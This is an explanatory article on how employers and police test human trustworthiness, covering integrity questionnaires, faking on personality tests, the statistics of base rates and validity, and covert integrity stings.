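# Testing the trustworthiness of people who know they may be tested: faking, lie scales, polygraphs and police integrity stings

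## Background: how institutions test for trustworthiness, and why it is hard

Employers, security agencies and police forces need people who behave honestly when nobody is checking. They try to find them with methods such as questionnaires, polygraph examinations and staged temptations. The difficulty with most of these methods is that people know they are being checked and have a reason to look good.

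The simplest method is to ask. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), quotes an item from a questionnaire for people applying to law enforcement jobs: "I have to admit it, I once took money from an employer." "False" is the answer most likely to get an applicant hired, so people who have taken money have a reason to give the same answer as people who haven't. Suppose that 20 of every 100 applicants have taken money and 4 of those 20 admit it. Of the 96 who deny it, 16 are lying. A denial therefore lowers the chance that an applicant has taken money only slightly, from 20% to about 17%.

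An admission is more informative, but it is also hard to interpret. The four who own up did take money, and most people in the field assume that past acts predict future acts better than beliefs or intentions do. But those four also told the truth when it could lose them the job. OTA calls this a logical conundrum, because confessing to a past wrong is itself an honest act. An employer who rejects everyone who confesses turns away the candid thieves and keeps the other 16. Someone who stole, lied about it on a first test and then reformed might answer truthfully the second time and get a worse score for it.

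### What people do in a test and what they tend to do

The employer cares about a person's disposition, which is how they tend to act across situations, including when nobody is watching. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* notes that we would not call someone honest if she told her friends the truth but regularly lied to her parents and teachers. A test samples conduct in one situation, and an unusual one, because the stakes are high and the subject knows that someone will read the answers.

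*Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) describes the philosopher John Doris's distinction between stability, which is acting the same way each time a similar situation recurs, and consistency, which is acting the same way across different situations. A cashier whose till balances every Friday shows stability, but her expense claims may still be dishonest. Doris and Gilbert Harman argued that most people lack consistent traits, citing experiments such as one from 1969 in which participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those sitting alone, 70% helped, compared with 7% of those sitting beside a stranger who did nothing. Critics replied that laboratory emergencies are artificial, and they could point to a study of 219 street-camera recordings of public aggression, in which at least one bystander intervened about 91% of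 the time. This evidence is about helping, so it bears on theft only by analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that people who behave well in an assessment room will also behave well in a stockroom.

Philosophers have also described how a thing can have a tendency without showing it, or show one it lacked until it was tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects such cases as counterexamples to the obvious definition, on which a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M were C to occur. By that definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. A glass in thick packing material would not break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile, because the packing only masks the disposition. In another case, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch it and makes the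 wire live at that instant. Anyone who touches the wire to find out whether it is live gets a shock, even though the wire was dead a moment before. Cases like the wire are called "finkish", and Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that the mere coming together of two things may alter how they are disposed to act.

Both cases have counterparts in personnel work. A clerk who would pocket cash but knows about the camera over the till resembles the glass in its packing. An applicant who becomes scrupulous, perhaps sincerely, for the length of an assessment resembles the wire. Some philosophers defend the definition by stating the condition more precisely. They say the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Whether or not this works as metaphysics, examiners should be equally precise about conditions. Being honest when watched and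 being honest when unwatched are two dispositions, and a test that the subject recognises gives direct evidence only of the first.

### Faking and self-deception

Nobody would accept an applicant's own word for how intelligent he is. Paulhus observes in *Self-Deception and Impression Management in Test Responses* that a good personality is one of the few things people rate as even more desirable than intelligence. We should therefore expect some applicants to misreport their personality.

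People fake good when they deliberately answer a test to look better than they believe they are. *Social Desirability Bias*, a textbook chapter on psychological measurement, traces the decision to fake to three beliefs: that they can change the impression they give, that doing so will affect the outcome, and that the outcome is worth having. A job applicant will often hold all three, while a student filling in the same form for a research project may hold none, so psychologists treat faking as a response to a situation rather than a fixed trait.

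People can also give overly favourable answers because they deceive themselves. Someone may sincerely agree that "My first impressions about people are always right", an item from a Paulhus questionnaire quoted in *The Self-Report Method*, though this can hardly be true of anyone. Paulhus's *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984) is an influential attempt to distinguish self-deception from lying. Working with undergraduates, he analysed which of the common scales for overly favourable answering rose and fell together, and found two main clusters, which he named self-deception and impression management (roughly, faking). He then compared anonymous answers with public ones. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most in public, as one would expect if people were adjusting their answers for an audience. He recommended correcting personality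 scores for impression management but not for self-deception.

The distinction is clear enough as an idea but harder to recover from questionnaire answers. Dodaj's *Social Desirability and Self-Reports* tested a later version of the model on 200 students, who answered once honestly, once as an ideal applicant for a manager's job and once as an ideal applicant for a teacher's. It found no separate conscious and unconscious parts. A third kind of person really is unusually good and says so, and his answers may look just like a faker's. The Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* says the problem of separating a flattering style from real virtue "has yet to be solved".

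A little algebra shows why asking more questions does not help. Write a person's score as

X = T + S + E

where T is the disposition that the test is after, S is the shift that comes from wanting to look good, and E is random error such as a misread question. Over many questions the random errors tend to cancel. S does not cancel, because it pushes in the same direction each time. Nor can an examiner simply estimate S and subtract it, since S and T may be related: if more conscientious people also present themselves more carefully, taking out the one removes some of the other.

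### Four courses open to an institution

An institution can ask anyway and accept that many people will shade the truth, betting that honest and dishonest people will still answer differently on average. Ordinary personality questionnaires rely on this approach, as do the integrity tests that OTA studied. These are written questionnaires meant to identify job applicants who are likely to engage in counterproductive work behaviour, meaning theft, sabotage, unjustified absence and other conduct that harms an employer. OTA estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used such tests, mostly to fill jobs such as retail clerk. Some items are openly about theft ("Do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?"), while others have a disguised purpose ("How often do you blush?").

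An institution can also try to catch people who fake their answers. A lie scale uses items such as "I never gossip", where a very virtuous answer is hard to believe. In a polygraph test, the examiner uses a record of bodily reactions to judge whether the person is lying.

A third approach is to make faking harder. Test designers can make respondents choose between statements that look equally good (forced choice), or warn them that there are ways to spot false answers. They can also measure character indirectly, or ask former colleagues the questions instead, since colleagues have less to gain from a flattering answer.

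Subjects know they are being assessed in all of these methods. The remaining option is to test people without their knowledge, which is the second meaning of "integrity test". *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from DCAF, a Geneva foundation that advises on police reform, defines an integrity test as a simulated event in which an officer unwittingly gets a chance to misbehave while others monitor him. For example, an actor might offer a traffic officer a bribe. Because the literature uses the same name for two very different tests, readers should check which one an author means. From here on, "written integrity test" means the questionnaire, and "covert integrity test" or "sting" means the staged situation. DCAF warns that officers who realise a scene is staged change their behaviour, so stings do not entirely avoid the problem of people knowing they are being tested.

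### The numbers used to judge a test

Five statistics come up often with these methods, and one study that OTA reports illustrates three of them. An employer gave a written integrity test to 3,790 people, hired them all regardless of score, and later dismissed 91 of them for dishonesty.

| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 75 | 16 | 91 |
| Not caught | 2,145 | 1,554 | 3,699 |
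| Total | 2,220 | 1,570 | 3,790 |

For now, we can treat everyone who was caught as dishonest and everyone else as honest. The base rate, which is the share of dishonest people in the group, is then 2.4% (91 of 3,790). Sensitivity, the share of dishonest people whom the test flags, is high at 82% (75 of 91). But the false positive rate, the share of honest people whom the test wrongly flags, is also high at 58% (2,145 of 3,699).

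The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of *flagged* people who are honest, which here is 2,145 of 2,220, or 97%. That share is so high partly because so many people fail the test and partly because the base rate is so low. When few people are thieves, even a good test flags mostly honest people. If the same test, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, were given to a workforce in which 35% are dishonest, about 43% of those who fail would be dishonest instead of 3%.

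The 35% figure is based on a survey of more than 9,000 employees, in which 35% of those in retail reported some involvement in theft. Most of that was misuse of the staff discount; only 6.6% said they had taken merchandise. So the base rate depends heavily on what counts as dishonest, and on whether one uses what employees report or what employers detect.

This is also the weak point in the table. Some of the 3,699 surely stole without getting caught, and if most of those people failed the test, it did better than it appears. The error can also run the other way. OTA considers the possibility that the thieves who do best on the test are also the best at evading detection, in which case the study would miss the people an employer most needs to find. The test's publisher ran the study, and OTA judged research of this sort too weak to show that such tests reliably predict dishonesty at work.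 The publishers disagreed sharply. In *Integrity Testing*, a rebuttal written partly by people from test companies, Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) called OTA's report misleading.

Validity is how well a score predicts the conduct of interest, usually given as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Suppose 100 of 200 employees pass a test and 100 fail, and 100 of the 200 later break a rule. With a validity of 0, 50 of those who passed and 50 of those who failed would be rule-breakers. With a validity of 0.30, the numbers would be 35 and 65. The correlations that OTA cites between written integrity tests and later counterproductive behaviour ranged from 0.16 to 0.62, nearly all of them below 0.35. A low base rate reduces the correlation. In the table above it is only 0.08, even though the employer caught those who passed less than a third as often as those who failed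 (1.0% against 3.4%). A small correlation can therefore accompany a difference that an employer would care about.

The standardised difference, or d, is the gap between two group averages, counted in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If applicants average 55 on a conscientiousness scale, people with nothing to gain average 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant then outscores about 69% of the other group. Researchers who compared the honesty scores of convicted felons with those of job applicants found gaps as large as d = 2, at which the average member of one group outscores about 98% of the other. But OTA questioned whether convicted felons have much in common with an employee who pilfers small amounts of merchandise. If they don't, these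 gaps don't show that the tests can identify such an employee.

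## Measuring how much job applicants fake

Researchers have measured faking by telling volunteers to fake, by comparing job applicants with people who aren't applying for anything, and by testing the same people twice, once as applicants and once with little at stake. Among real applicants, estimates of the average effect range from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to nearly half of one, and estimates of the share who fake range from about 5% to 50%. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison.

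Most of these studies use questionnaires about the "Big Five" personality traits, which are conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and openness to experience. None of these is honesty, so the results apply only indirectly to honesty tests. The closest trait is probably conscientiousness, which is roughly how careful and dependable someone is.

### Telling people to fake

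A typical experiment comes from König and Jansen's *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?* (2017). They showed 187 Swiss management assistants a job advertisement from a fictitious company that wanted someone who was, among other things, conscientious and even-tempered. The participants filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as if they were applying, with a prize of 50 Swiss francs for the best 5%. Half an hour later they filled it in again, this time honestly. König and Jansen measured faking as the difference between the two scores, adjusted for each person's honest score.

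The experimenters also told a random half of the group that administrators score such tests by averaging the answers on each trait. This half faked more than the other half on conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Not all applicants know how the tests are scored. In earlier interviews, some thought a strong answer might look obstinate, and others believed the test checked whether they were consistent. Even the informed participants rarely reached the highest possible score. Some may not have known which answer the employer wanted, and others may have thought faking was wrong.

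Experiments like this show how much people can fake when asked to. An early meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Ones, Viswesvaran and Korbin put the gain from faking at nearly half a standard deviation, and Viswesvaran and Ones published another in 1999. But people told to fake all have much the same motive, while real applicants differ in how badly they want the job and how they feel about lying to get it.

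### Comparing applicants with other people

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (d = 0.45), emotional stability (0.44), openness (0.13) and extraversion (0.11). The average applicant outscored about 67% of non-applicants on conscientiousness, but only about 54% on extraversion. These gaps were smaller than the ones Viswesvaran and Ones had found in experiments, so applicants on average don't seem to fake as much as they could.

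The order of the gaps also changed substantially for some jobs, including sales, and Birkeland and colleagues took this to mean that applicants exaggerate whatever they think the job calls for. A specialist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Who's More Motivated to Fake It on a Personality Test* gave the example of a sales applicant who claims to love interacting with people even if he doesn't like it.

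However, part of any gap between applicants and others may be real, because researchers can't assign people at random to want a job. Sociable people, for example, may be more likely to apply for sales jobs. The average gap also doesn't show how many applicants faked. A gap of 0.45 standard deviations would appear if every applicant inflated his score by that much, but also if 30% of them inflated theirs by 1.5 and the rest were honest. These situations are very different for an employer, and researchers can tell them apart only by following individuals.

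### Testing the same people twice

In *Do applicants fake?*, Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007) asked people who had applied for a job to take the same questionnaire again and answer honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores as applicants, depending on which confidence interval the researchers used. The changes in ranking were large enough to affect who would get the job.

The confidence interval matters because random error also moves scores from one testing to the next. To class someone as a faker, a researcher first works out how far scores typically drift between two testings and then counts only those whose scores moved further. If SD is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the correlation between the two testings, the typical drift is

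SD × √(2(1 − r))

Another meta-analysis, *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment*, puts the average r for conscientiousness at 0.72. That implies a typical drift of about 7.5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the results for three confidence intervals, assuming that the drift follows a bell curve. The last column assumes that every applicant inflates his score by 4.5 points, which matches the d of 0.45 above.

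| Confidence interval | Rise needed to count as a faker | Share counted if nobody fakes | Share counted if everybody adds 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 7.5 points | 16% | 35% |
| 90% | 12.3 points | 5% | 15% |
| 95% | 14.7 points | 2.5% | 9% |

A strict threshold can miss more than 90% of fakers when each fakes a little, while a lenient one wrongly flags about one honest person in six. The 30% to 50% that Griffith and colleagues found is therefore better read as the share of applicants whose scores rose noticeably than as the share who lied.

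Even a rise well beyond the threshold doesn't prove a lie, because applicants can reach the same score in different ways. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, distinguish applicants who claim the opposite of what they believe about themselves from those who make the truth sound better. They also describe "reactive" applicants, who give whatever answer the employer seems to want without asking themselves whether it is true.

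*Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) pooled 20 studies that tested the same people as applicants and in a low-stakes setting. Scores were moderately higher when people were applying. Because these studies compare people with themselves, they are better evidence of faking than comparisons of applicants with non-applicants. The effect was larger in studies that tested people as applicants first. People who have already answered candidly may remember their answers and feel bound by them, in which case studies that begin with the low-stakes test understate faking.

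One study of this type found much less. Ellingson, Sackett and Connelly (2007), in *Personality assessment across selection and development contexts*, identified 713 people who had taken the California Psychological Inventory twice. Some took it for job selection and some for their own development, where they had less reason to look good.

| First testing | Second testing | People |
|---|---|---|
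| Development | Development | 77 |
| Development | Selection | 108 |
| Selection | Development | 110 |
| Selection | Selection | 418 |

*Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects* (Hausknecht, 2010) reports that the 108 people who moved from development to selection gained 0.26 standard deviations on average. Part of that gain seems to come from taking the test a second time. When Ellingson and colleagues compared all four groups, they estimated that applying for a job raises scores by only about 0.075 standard deviations, which means the average applicant would outscore just 53% of the people with less at stake. But the sample consisted of managers and professionals, who may see less need to fake. People taking a test for development may also care what their employer thinks of the results, which would shrink the gap.

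### Rejected applicants who apply again

Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007), in *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, studied 5,266 people who were turned down for a job and reapplied six months later. These applicants had good reason to try different answers the second time, yet no more than 5.2% improved their scores on any scale, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. Only three people changed by more than a 95% threshold on all five scales. The researchers concluded that faking isn't a significant problem in real hiring. Hogan Assessments' *How to defend personality measurement* summarises the result as 95% unchanged, 2.5% up and 2.5% down, which is about what measurement error alone would produce at that threshold. The company sells the questionnaire and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

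The main reply is that the stakes were high both times. In the earlier formula, a person's first score is T + S + E₁ and the second is T + S + E₂. Subtracting one from the other cancels both the true disposition (T) and the shift from wanting to look good (S), so someone who exaggerated equally both times looks the same as someone who was honest both times. Hogan and colleagues accept something close to this. Their verdict, as Tett and Simonet quote it, was "all faking all the time", and Hogan and colleagues took this to mean that faking doesn't matter, because people also manage the impression they make at work.

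The study shows that these applicants rarely changed their answers much, but they may not have known they should. They were outsiders applying for a customer service job, and Hausknecht points out that some companies give feedback on test results only to internal candidates. Other researchers, cited by Tett and Simonet, suggest that the personality scores had little effect on the hiring decision and that applicants worked on the other tests instead.

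Candidates' scores change more when they know more. Hausknecht studied candidates for supervisory jobs at a large service company, 357 of whom went through the process twice. Those who had failed the first time gained as much as 0.40 to 0.60 standard deviations on some traits, while those who had passed gave much the same answers again. Some of this gain is regression to the mean, because some people who fail a test were unlucky, and bad luck tends not to repeat. With a correlation of 0.72 between testings, someone who starts one standard deviation below average should gain about 0.28 standard deviations without changing his approach. That could explain a good part of the 0.40 to 0.60, but it is unlikely to explain the gains of more than one standard deviation that Hausknecht found on several subscales among people who had started low.

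Hausknecht also cites a study of 470 managers at a large retailer who took a promotion test twice and gained between 0.72 and 1.17. *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking* (2011), which appears to concern the same retailer, covers 32,311 applicants. Some of them answered every question with a 1 or a 5, the most extreme options. Over time this became more common among the company's own staff but not among outsiders, as if a rumour about how to pass were going round. Staff who failed and tried again raised their scores substantially and gave more of these extreme answers. These studies suggest that people change their answers when they know the test is holding them back and have some idea what to change. Outsiders may know neither, so their stable scores are weak evidence that they were honest.

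### Who fakes more

To fake well, an applicant has to work out what the employer wants. If more intelligent people are better at this, intelligence should correlate with flattering personality scores among applicants but not among people with nothing at stake. *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores* (Schilling, Becker and colleagues, 2021) tested this prediction on 66 studies with 46,265 participants. The table gives the correlation between cognitive ability and each trait, corrected where possible for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability.

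| Trait | Not applying | Real applicants | Simulated applicants in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Emotional stability | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The correlations rise from left to right for every trait, as the theory predicts, but among real applicants the effect is small. With a correlation of 0.08, about 53 of every 100 applicants of above-average intelligence will score above average on conscientiousness, instead of 50. The laboratory correlations are probably higher because everyone there has been given the same motive to fake, so differences in skill stand out more. Seven very large samples of real applicants, which Schilling and colleagues left out so that they wouldn't outweigh the rest, gave nearly identical results. Verbal tests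 showed weaker correlations than nonverbal ones, although the researchers had expected verbal ability to matter most because a faker has to understand the questions.

How much an applicant can fake also depends on how he would score if he answered honestly. The lower his honest score, the more room he has to raise it, and someone already near the top of the scale has almost none. Tett and Simonet infer that the biggest fakers are likely to be the opposite of what the employer is looking for. Their inference is based on how much people can fake, and some of those who could fake the most will still answer candidly.

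### Why no design observes the true score

All of these designs compare one questionnaire score with another. Ignoring random error, let an applicant's score be T + S₁ and the same person's low-stakes score be T + S₂, where T is the true level of the trait and S₁ and S₂ are the amounts of exaggeration. The difference, S₁ − S₂, equals the applicant's full exaggeration only if S₂ is zero, which it often isn't. Someone who exaggerates just as much in the follow-up shows no difference, and self-deception, which is probably present both times, cancels out. The difference can also overstate the exaggeration, because a person who has just been told to be honest may become too modest. When the comparison is between applicants and other people, T may differ as well.

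Hogan and his colleagues go further and argue that there is no real self to check the answers against, only a person's reputation with others. An employer worried about theft doesn't have to settle that question, because an employee either stole or didn't. But employers don't detect every theft, as the study of 3,790 new hires illustrated, so their records can't supply the true score either.

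## Judging whether faking spoils a hiring decision

An employer can tolerate some faking if the people who score well still turn out to be better employees. Psychologists disagree about whether they do, partly because they measure the harm from faking differently. Those who think faking is harmless usually cite how well the test predicts job performance (its validity), which seems to fall only slightly. Others think faking does harm because it can greatly change who gets hired.

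### The case that faking hardly matters

If faking ruins a test, its scores should predict performance worse among people whose answers look too good to be true than among everyone else. *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) reports that when Hough and colleagues checked this in 1990, validity differed significantly between the groups in fewer than a third of the comparisons. Tett and Simonet list several studies that found little or no effect, including one by Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996). In *Substance versus style*, Smith and Ellingson (2002) studied real-world settings rather than telling people to fake, and found that flattering answers made little difference to what the tests measured.

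The paper by Morgeson and colleagues grew out of a discussion among five former editors of the field's two main journals, who disagreed about how much faking matters. One of them, John Hollenbeck, argued that faking raises most applicants' scores by the same amount. If everyone's score rises equally, the ranking and the validity stay the same. People who fake by different amounts do change the ranking, but Hollenbeck thought only a drastic change in the ranking would visibly lower correlations that are already small.

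Some psychologists go further and regard faking as a useful skill. Hollenbeck pointed out that Disney's staff have to seem happy every day, even while children are stamping on their feet, and asked how someone who can't fake a questionnaire item would manage it. Another editor, Kevin Murphy, worried more about people who know what they ought to say in a high-stakes situation but can't or won't say it. Some evidence supports them. Tett and Simonet, who reject this view, cite a 2015 study by Ingold and colleagues in which people who faked more got better performance ratings from their supervisors.

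Whether the skill is useful depends on the job, though. Someone who can work out what an employer wants to hear may make a good theme park host, but the same ability helps a thief get a stockroom job. A 1998 study found that fakers sold more, while a 2020 study of retail sales found no relationship. More relevant to an employer who wants honest staff, Peterson and colleagues (2011) found that people who faked on a conscientiousness scale engaged in more counterproductive work behaviour. Tett and Simonet cite two other studies with similar results.

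### The case that it changes who gets the job

Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, compared job applicants with current employees on a Big Five questionnaire. The applicants distorted their answers more, and some distorted them much more than others, enough to affect hiring decisions. The problem is worse when an employer hires the highest scorers and has few vacancies. Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022) give an extreme example in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*. If only three of 100 applicants fake, but they get the top three scores and there are three vacancies, the employer hires only fakers.

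Michael Campion, another of the editors, described a very selective employer that found that 5% of candidates had perfect scores. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could be so virtuous. These candidates were taking places from an equal number of more honest ones, which Campion considered an ethical problem even if the test predicted performance as well as before.

Hollenbeck accepted that people can miss out on a job because of faking, but replied in *Are We Getting Fooled Again?* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) that any prediction about one person is very uncertain, even with a much better test, and that tests are useful because employers make many decisions. He also argued that a perfectly conscientious person who answers all 20 items the right way will always be at the top, because nobody can beat a perfect score. But fakers can match it, and an employer with more perfect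 scores than vacancies cannot tell who answered honestly.

Faking can also change what a score measures. Tett and Simonet imagine a company that tests wedding planners for conscientiousness before hiring them. If high scores come from social skill instead, the company may still hire people who do reasonably well, but it hasn't measured the trait it wanted. A 1993 study by Schmit and Ryan suggests that scores do change meaning in this way. The average correlation between the five personality traits was about 0.01 among students and 0.34 among applicants, as if many of the applicants were describing one ideal employee.

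### An example with 100 applicants

Both sides can be right about the same group of people. Suppose 100 people apply for a job. Their true conscientiousness follows a bell curve, and the test would measure it perfectly if everyone were honest. Thirty applicants fake their answers, and each raises their score by one standard deviation. On average they are as conscientious as the other 70, and faking itself has no effect on how well they would do the job. True conscientiousness correlates 0.20 with job performance, and the employer hires the top scorers.

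The true scores have a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1, and faking adds 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 to this. The correlation between test scores and true scores is therefore

1 / √1.21 ≈ 0.91

and validity falls from 0.20 to about 0.18. The table shows what would happen on average over many such groups. It gives job performance in standard deviations above that of the average applicant.

| | Employer hires 10 | Employer hires 50 |
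|---|---|---|
| Share of those hired who faked | 70% | 46% |
| Honest applicants who lose a place to a faker | 4 | 8 |
| Average performance of those hired if nobody fakes | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Average performance of those hired if 30 people fake | 0.31 | 0.14 |

When the employer hires ten people, seven have faked, although three of the seven would have got the job anyway. The other four take places from honest applicants who are, on average, half a standard deviation more conscientious. The employer will hardly notice, because the average performance of the new staff drops by only 0.04 standard deviations.

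Researchers would also struggle to detect a fall in validity from 0.20 to 0.18. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need roughly 40,000 people in each of the two groups they compare. Most studies are far too small for this, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that faking is harmless. The evidence that faking does affect validity has the same problem. Campion counted eight studies that found an effect and ten that found none, but Hollenbeck suspected that few or none of the eight had shown a statistically significant difference between two correlations.

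People with low true scores have more to gain by faking, but the example assumes that fakers are as conscientious as everyone else. If the 30 fakers are instead, on average, half a standard deviation less conscientious than the other 70, validity is still about 0.18, but fakers make up only about half of the ten people hired. Just one or two of those fakers would have been hired if they had answered honestly, so about four honest applicants still lose jobs to fakers.

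The assumption that faking is unrelated to job performance matters much more. If fakers do the job about 0.1 standard deviations better than equally conscientious people who answered honestly, validity stays at 0.20, and the psychologists who call faking a skill are right from the employer's point of view. If they do it half a standard deviation worse, validity drops to about 0.09.

### How much validity there is to lose

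Most of the former editors thought faking was a minor problem compared with the low validity of personality tests. Campion reviewed 12 meta-analyses and found that personality tests had a median correlation of 0.10 with job performance, compared with 0.20 for tests of cognitive ability. Neal Schmitt, another former editor, noted that the validity of personality tests had barely changed in decades. The average was 0.09 in a 1965 review, and the most predictive of the five traits reached 0.13 in a 1991 meta-analysis that helped make the tests popular again.

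He thought researchers had become more optimistic because they had started to correct the figures statistically. These corrections estimate what the correlation would be if, for example, supervisors rated performance without error. They raise Campion's median from 0.10 to 0.18. Robert Dipboye, also a former editor, doubted that lying had much to do with the low figures. He thought many people don't know how to interpret an item such as "I read a lot", and that others describe the person they hope to become.

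*In support of personality assessment in organizational settings*, by Ones, Dilchert and colleagues, was one of two replies published the same year. It argued that many professionally developed tests have useful validity, and gave a corrected validity of 0.23 for all five traits together in predicting overall job performance. Morgeson and colleagues responded that this was no better than the corrected figure for conscientiousness alone, and that even the best combination of the five left more than 90% of the variation in performance unexplained. Even so, the ten people hired in the example above perform about a third of a standard deviation better than ten people picked at random, which may justify a cheap questionnaire.

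Tett and Christiansen (2007) objected to the averaging. If a trait helps in one job and hurts in another, the positive and negative correlations cancel out, and the average understates the test's value to an employer who has worked out which traits the job needs. Morgeson and colleagues thought this possible, provided researchers say which traits should matter, and in which direction, before looking at the data. Tett and Christiansen also took faking more seriously than Ones and her colleagues did, but the evidence they cited was mixed. One meta-analysis found higher validity among applicants than among current employees (0.20 against 0.15), while another found lower validity among applicants (0.06 against 0.09).

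### What happens with real applicants

The obvious way to settle the dispute is to test real applicants, hire some of them and measure their performance later. Researchers rarely do this. Most test current employees and collect their supervisors' ratings at the same time, which is quicker and cheaper. But these employees already have the job, so they have less reason to fake.

Watrin and colleagues searched 40 years of journals for studies that related scores on conscientiousness questionnaires to supervisors' ratings of job performance. Only about 12% had tested real applicants and measured their performance later. The average correlation between scores and ratings was 0.14 for applicants and 0.18 for current employees, which isn't a statistically significant difference. But the average for applicants comes from only ten samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.20, so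 the correlation for applicants could be less than half the one for employees, or slightly above it. Watrin and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knows whether these questionnaires still predict performance when people fake.

Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025) had more evidence for their meta-analysis, *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings*. It covers personality tests in general and compares high-stakes settings, such as applicant testing, with low-stakes ones, such as assessments of existing staff.

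| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched studies | 0.17 (20 results, 8,883 people) | 0.13 (215 results, 68,372 people) |
| Matched studies | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The unmatched studies show the same gap of 0.04 that Watrin and colleagues found. But the two sets of studies being compared may differ in other ways, such as the jobs or tests involved. Matching is meant to remove such differences, and the matched studies show a far larger gap, with validity more than twice as high in low-stakes settings as in high-stakes ones. Loy and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that faking substantially reduces validity.

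The example with 100 applicants gives a rough idea of how much faking this would require. For validity to fall from 0.17 to 0.13, the 30 fakers would each have to add about 1.8 standard deviations to their scores instead of 1. For it to fall from 0.27 to 0.12, they would have to add about 4.4, which is more than most rating scales allow. Exaggeration unrelated to performance is therefore unlikely to explain the matched result on its own. Fakers may also be worse employees. If they add one standard deviation and do the job about two-thirds of a standard deviation worse than equally conscientious honest people, validity also falls from 0.27 to about 0.12.

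Some of the gap may have nothing to do with faking. An employer who hires by test score sees only how high scorers perform, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance unless researchers correct for it. Personality can also change after someone starts a new job, so an old score may no longer describe the person the supervisor is rating. The size of the loss is uncertain, but an employer shouldn't assume there is none.

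### What to check before relying on a validity figure

An employer should first find out who took the test. If they were existing staff or volunteers, Loy and colleagues recommend using the validity figure only for interim decisions until there are results from people with a real reason to fake. Their results suggest how far to discount it in the meantime. A low-stakes validity of 0.20 would fall to about 0.15 if it dropped in the same proportion as in the unmatched studies, and to about 0.09 if it dropped as in the matched ones.

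The next step is to check whether the publisher has corrected the figure, and for what. Morgeson and colleagues accept a correction for the narrow range of people hired if there are data on how narrow it was. But only three of the studies that Watrin and colleagues reviewed reported what share of applicants were hired, so such corrections often rest on assumptions. A correction for random error in the test is harder to justify, because the employer has to use the test with its errors.

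A test's measured validity also depends on which outcome it predicted and who reported that outcome. Conscientiousness correlates 0.45 with helpfulness to colleagues when people rate their own helpfulness, but only 0.04 when someone else rates it. A high validity may therefore mean only that people describe themselves consistently. And a test that predicts supervisors' ratings of overall performance may not predict theft, which supervisors often don't see.

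Small studies can produce impressive figures by chance. Morgeson and colleagues calculate that a study needs 193 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a validity of 0.20, which is more than many organisations hire for one type of job in a year. Employers should also ask about results that a test's publisher hasn't released. Campion remembered a test publisher phoning him more than 25 years earlier to ask how a study of its tests had turned out. He had found several significant correlations and many non-significant ones, but the caller wanted to hear only about the significant ones.

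An employer who already uses other tests needs to know what a personality questionnaire adds to them. More intelligent applicants get slightly more flattering personality scores, so a conscientiousness score may partly repeat the result of an ability test. Watrin and colleagues found no study that had given both kinds of test to real applicants and then followed them into the job.

Finally, the same validity can have different consequences depending on how the employer uses the scores. *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?*, from ITB Academic Tests, suggests that personality tests may be better for identifying very low scorers than for choosing among the best. Hollenbeck similarly said that a low scorer must lack the trait and be unable even to fake it. The example doesn't support this. If the employer turns away the ten lowest scorers and hires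 the other 90, nine or ten of those rejected are honest, compared with seven if nobody had faked. Two or three of them lose their places because they answered honestly while others faked. That is fewer than the four who lose out when the employer hires only the top ten.

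## Choosing a written integrity test

An employer who mainly wants to avoid theft and rule-breaking can buy a questionnaire designed for that purpose. Written integrity tests became more popular in the US after a 1988 law stopped most private employers from giving applicants polygraph tests. FindLaw cites an estimate that by 1990 employers were giving up to five million written integrity tests a year. Overt tests contain direct questions about applicants' views on theft and whether they have stolen. Personality-based tests have a less obvious purpose, and employers use them to estimate the risk from traits such as dependability. The table gives some invented examples.

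| Item | Kind of test | Answer that counts against the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Most people who handle cash have kept some of it at least once. | Overt | Agree |
| A good worker who takes home a sandwich without paying should keep his job. | Overt | Agree |
| What is the total value of the goods you have taken from employers? | Overt | A large sum |
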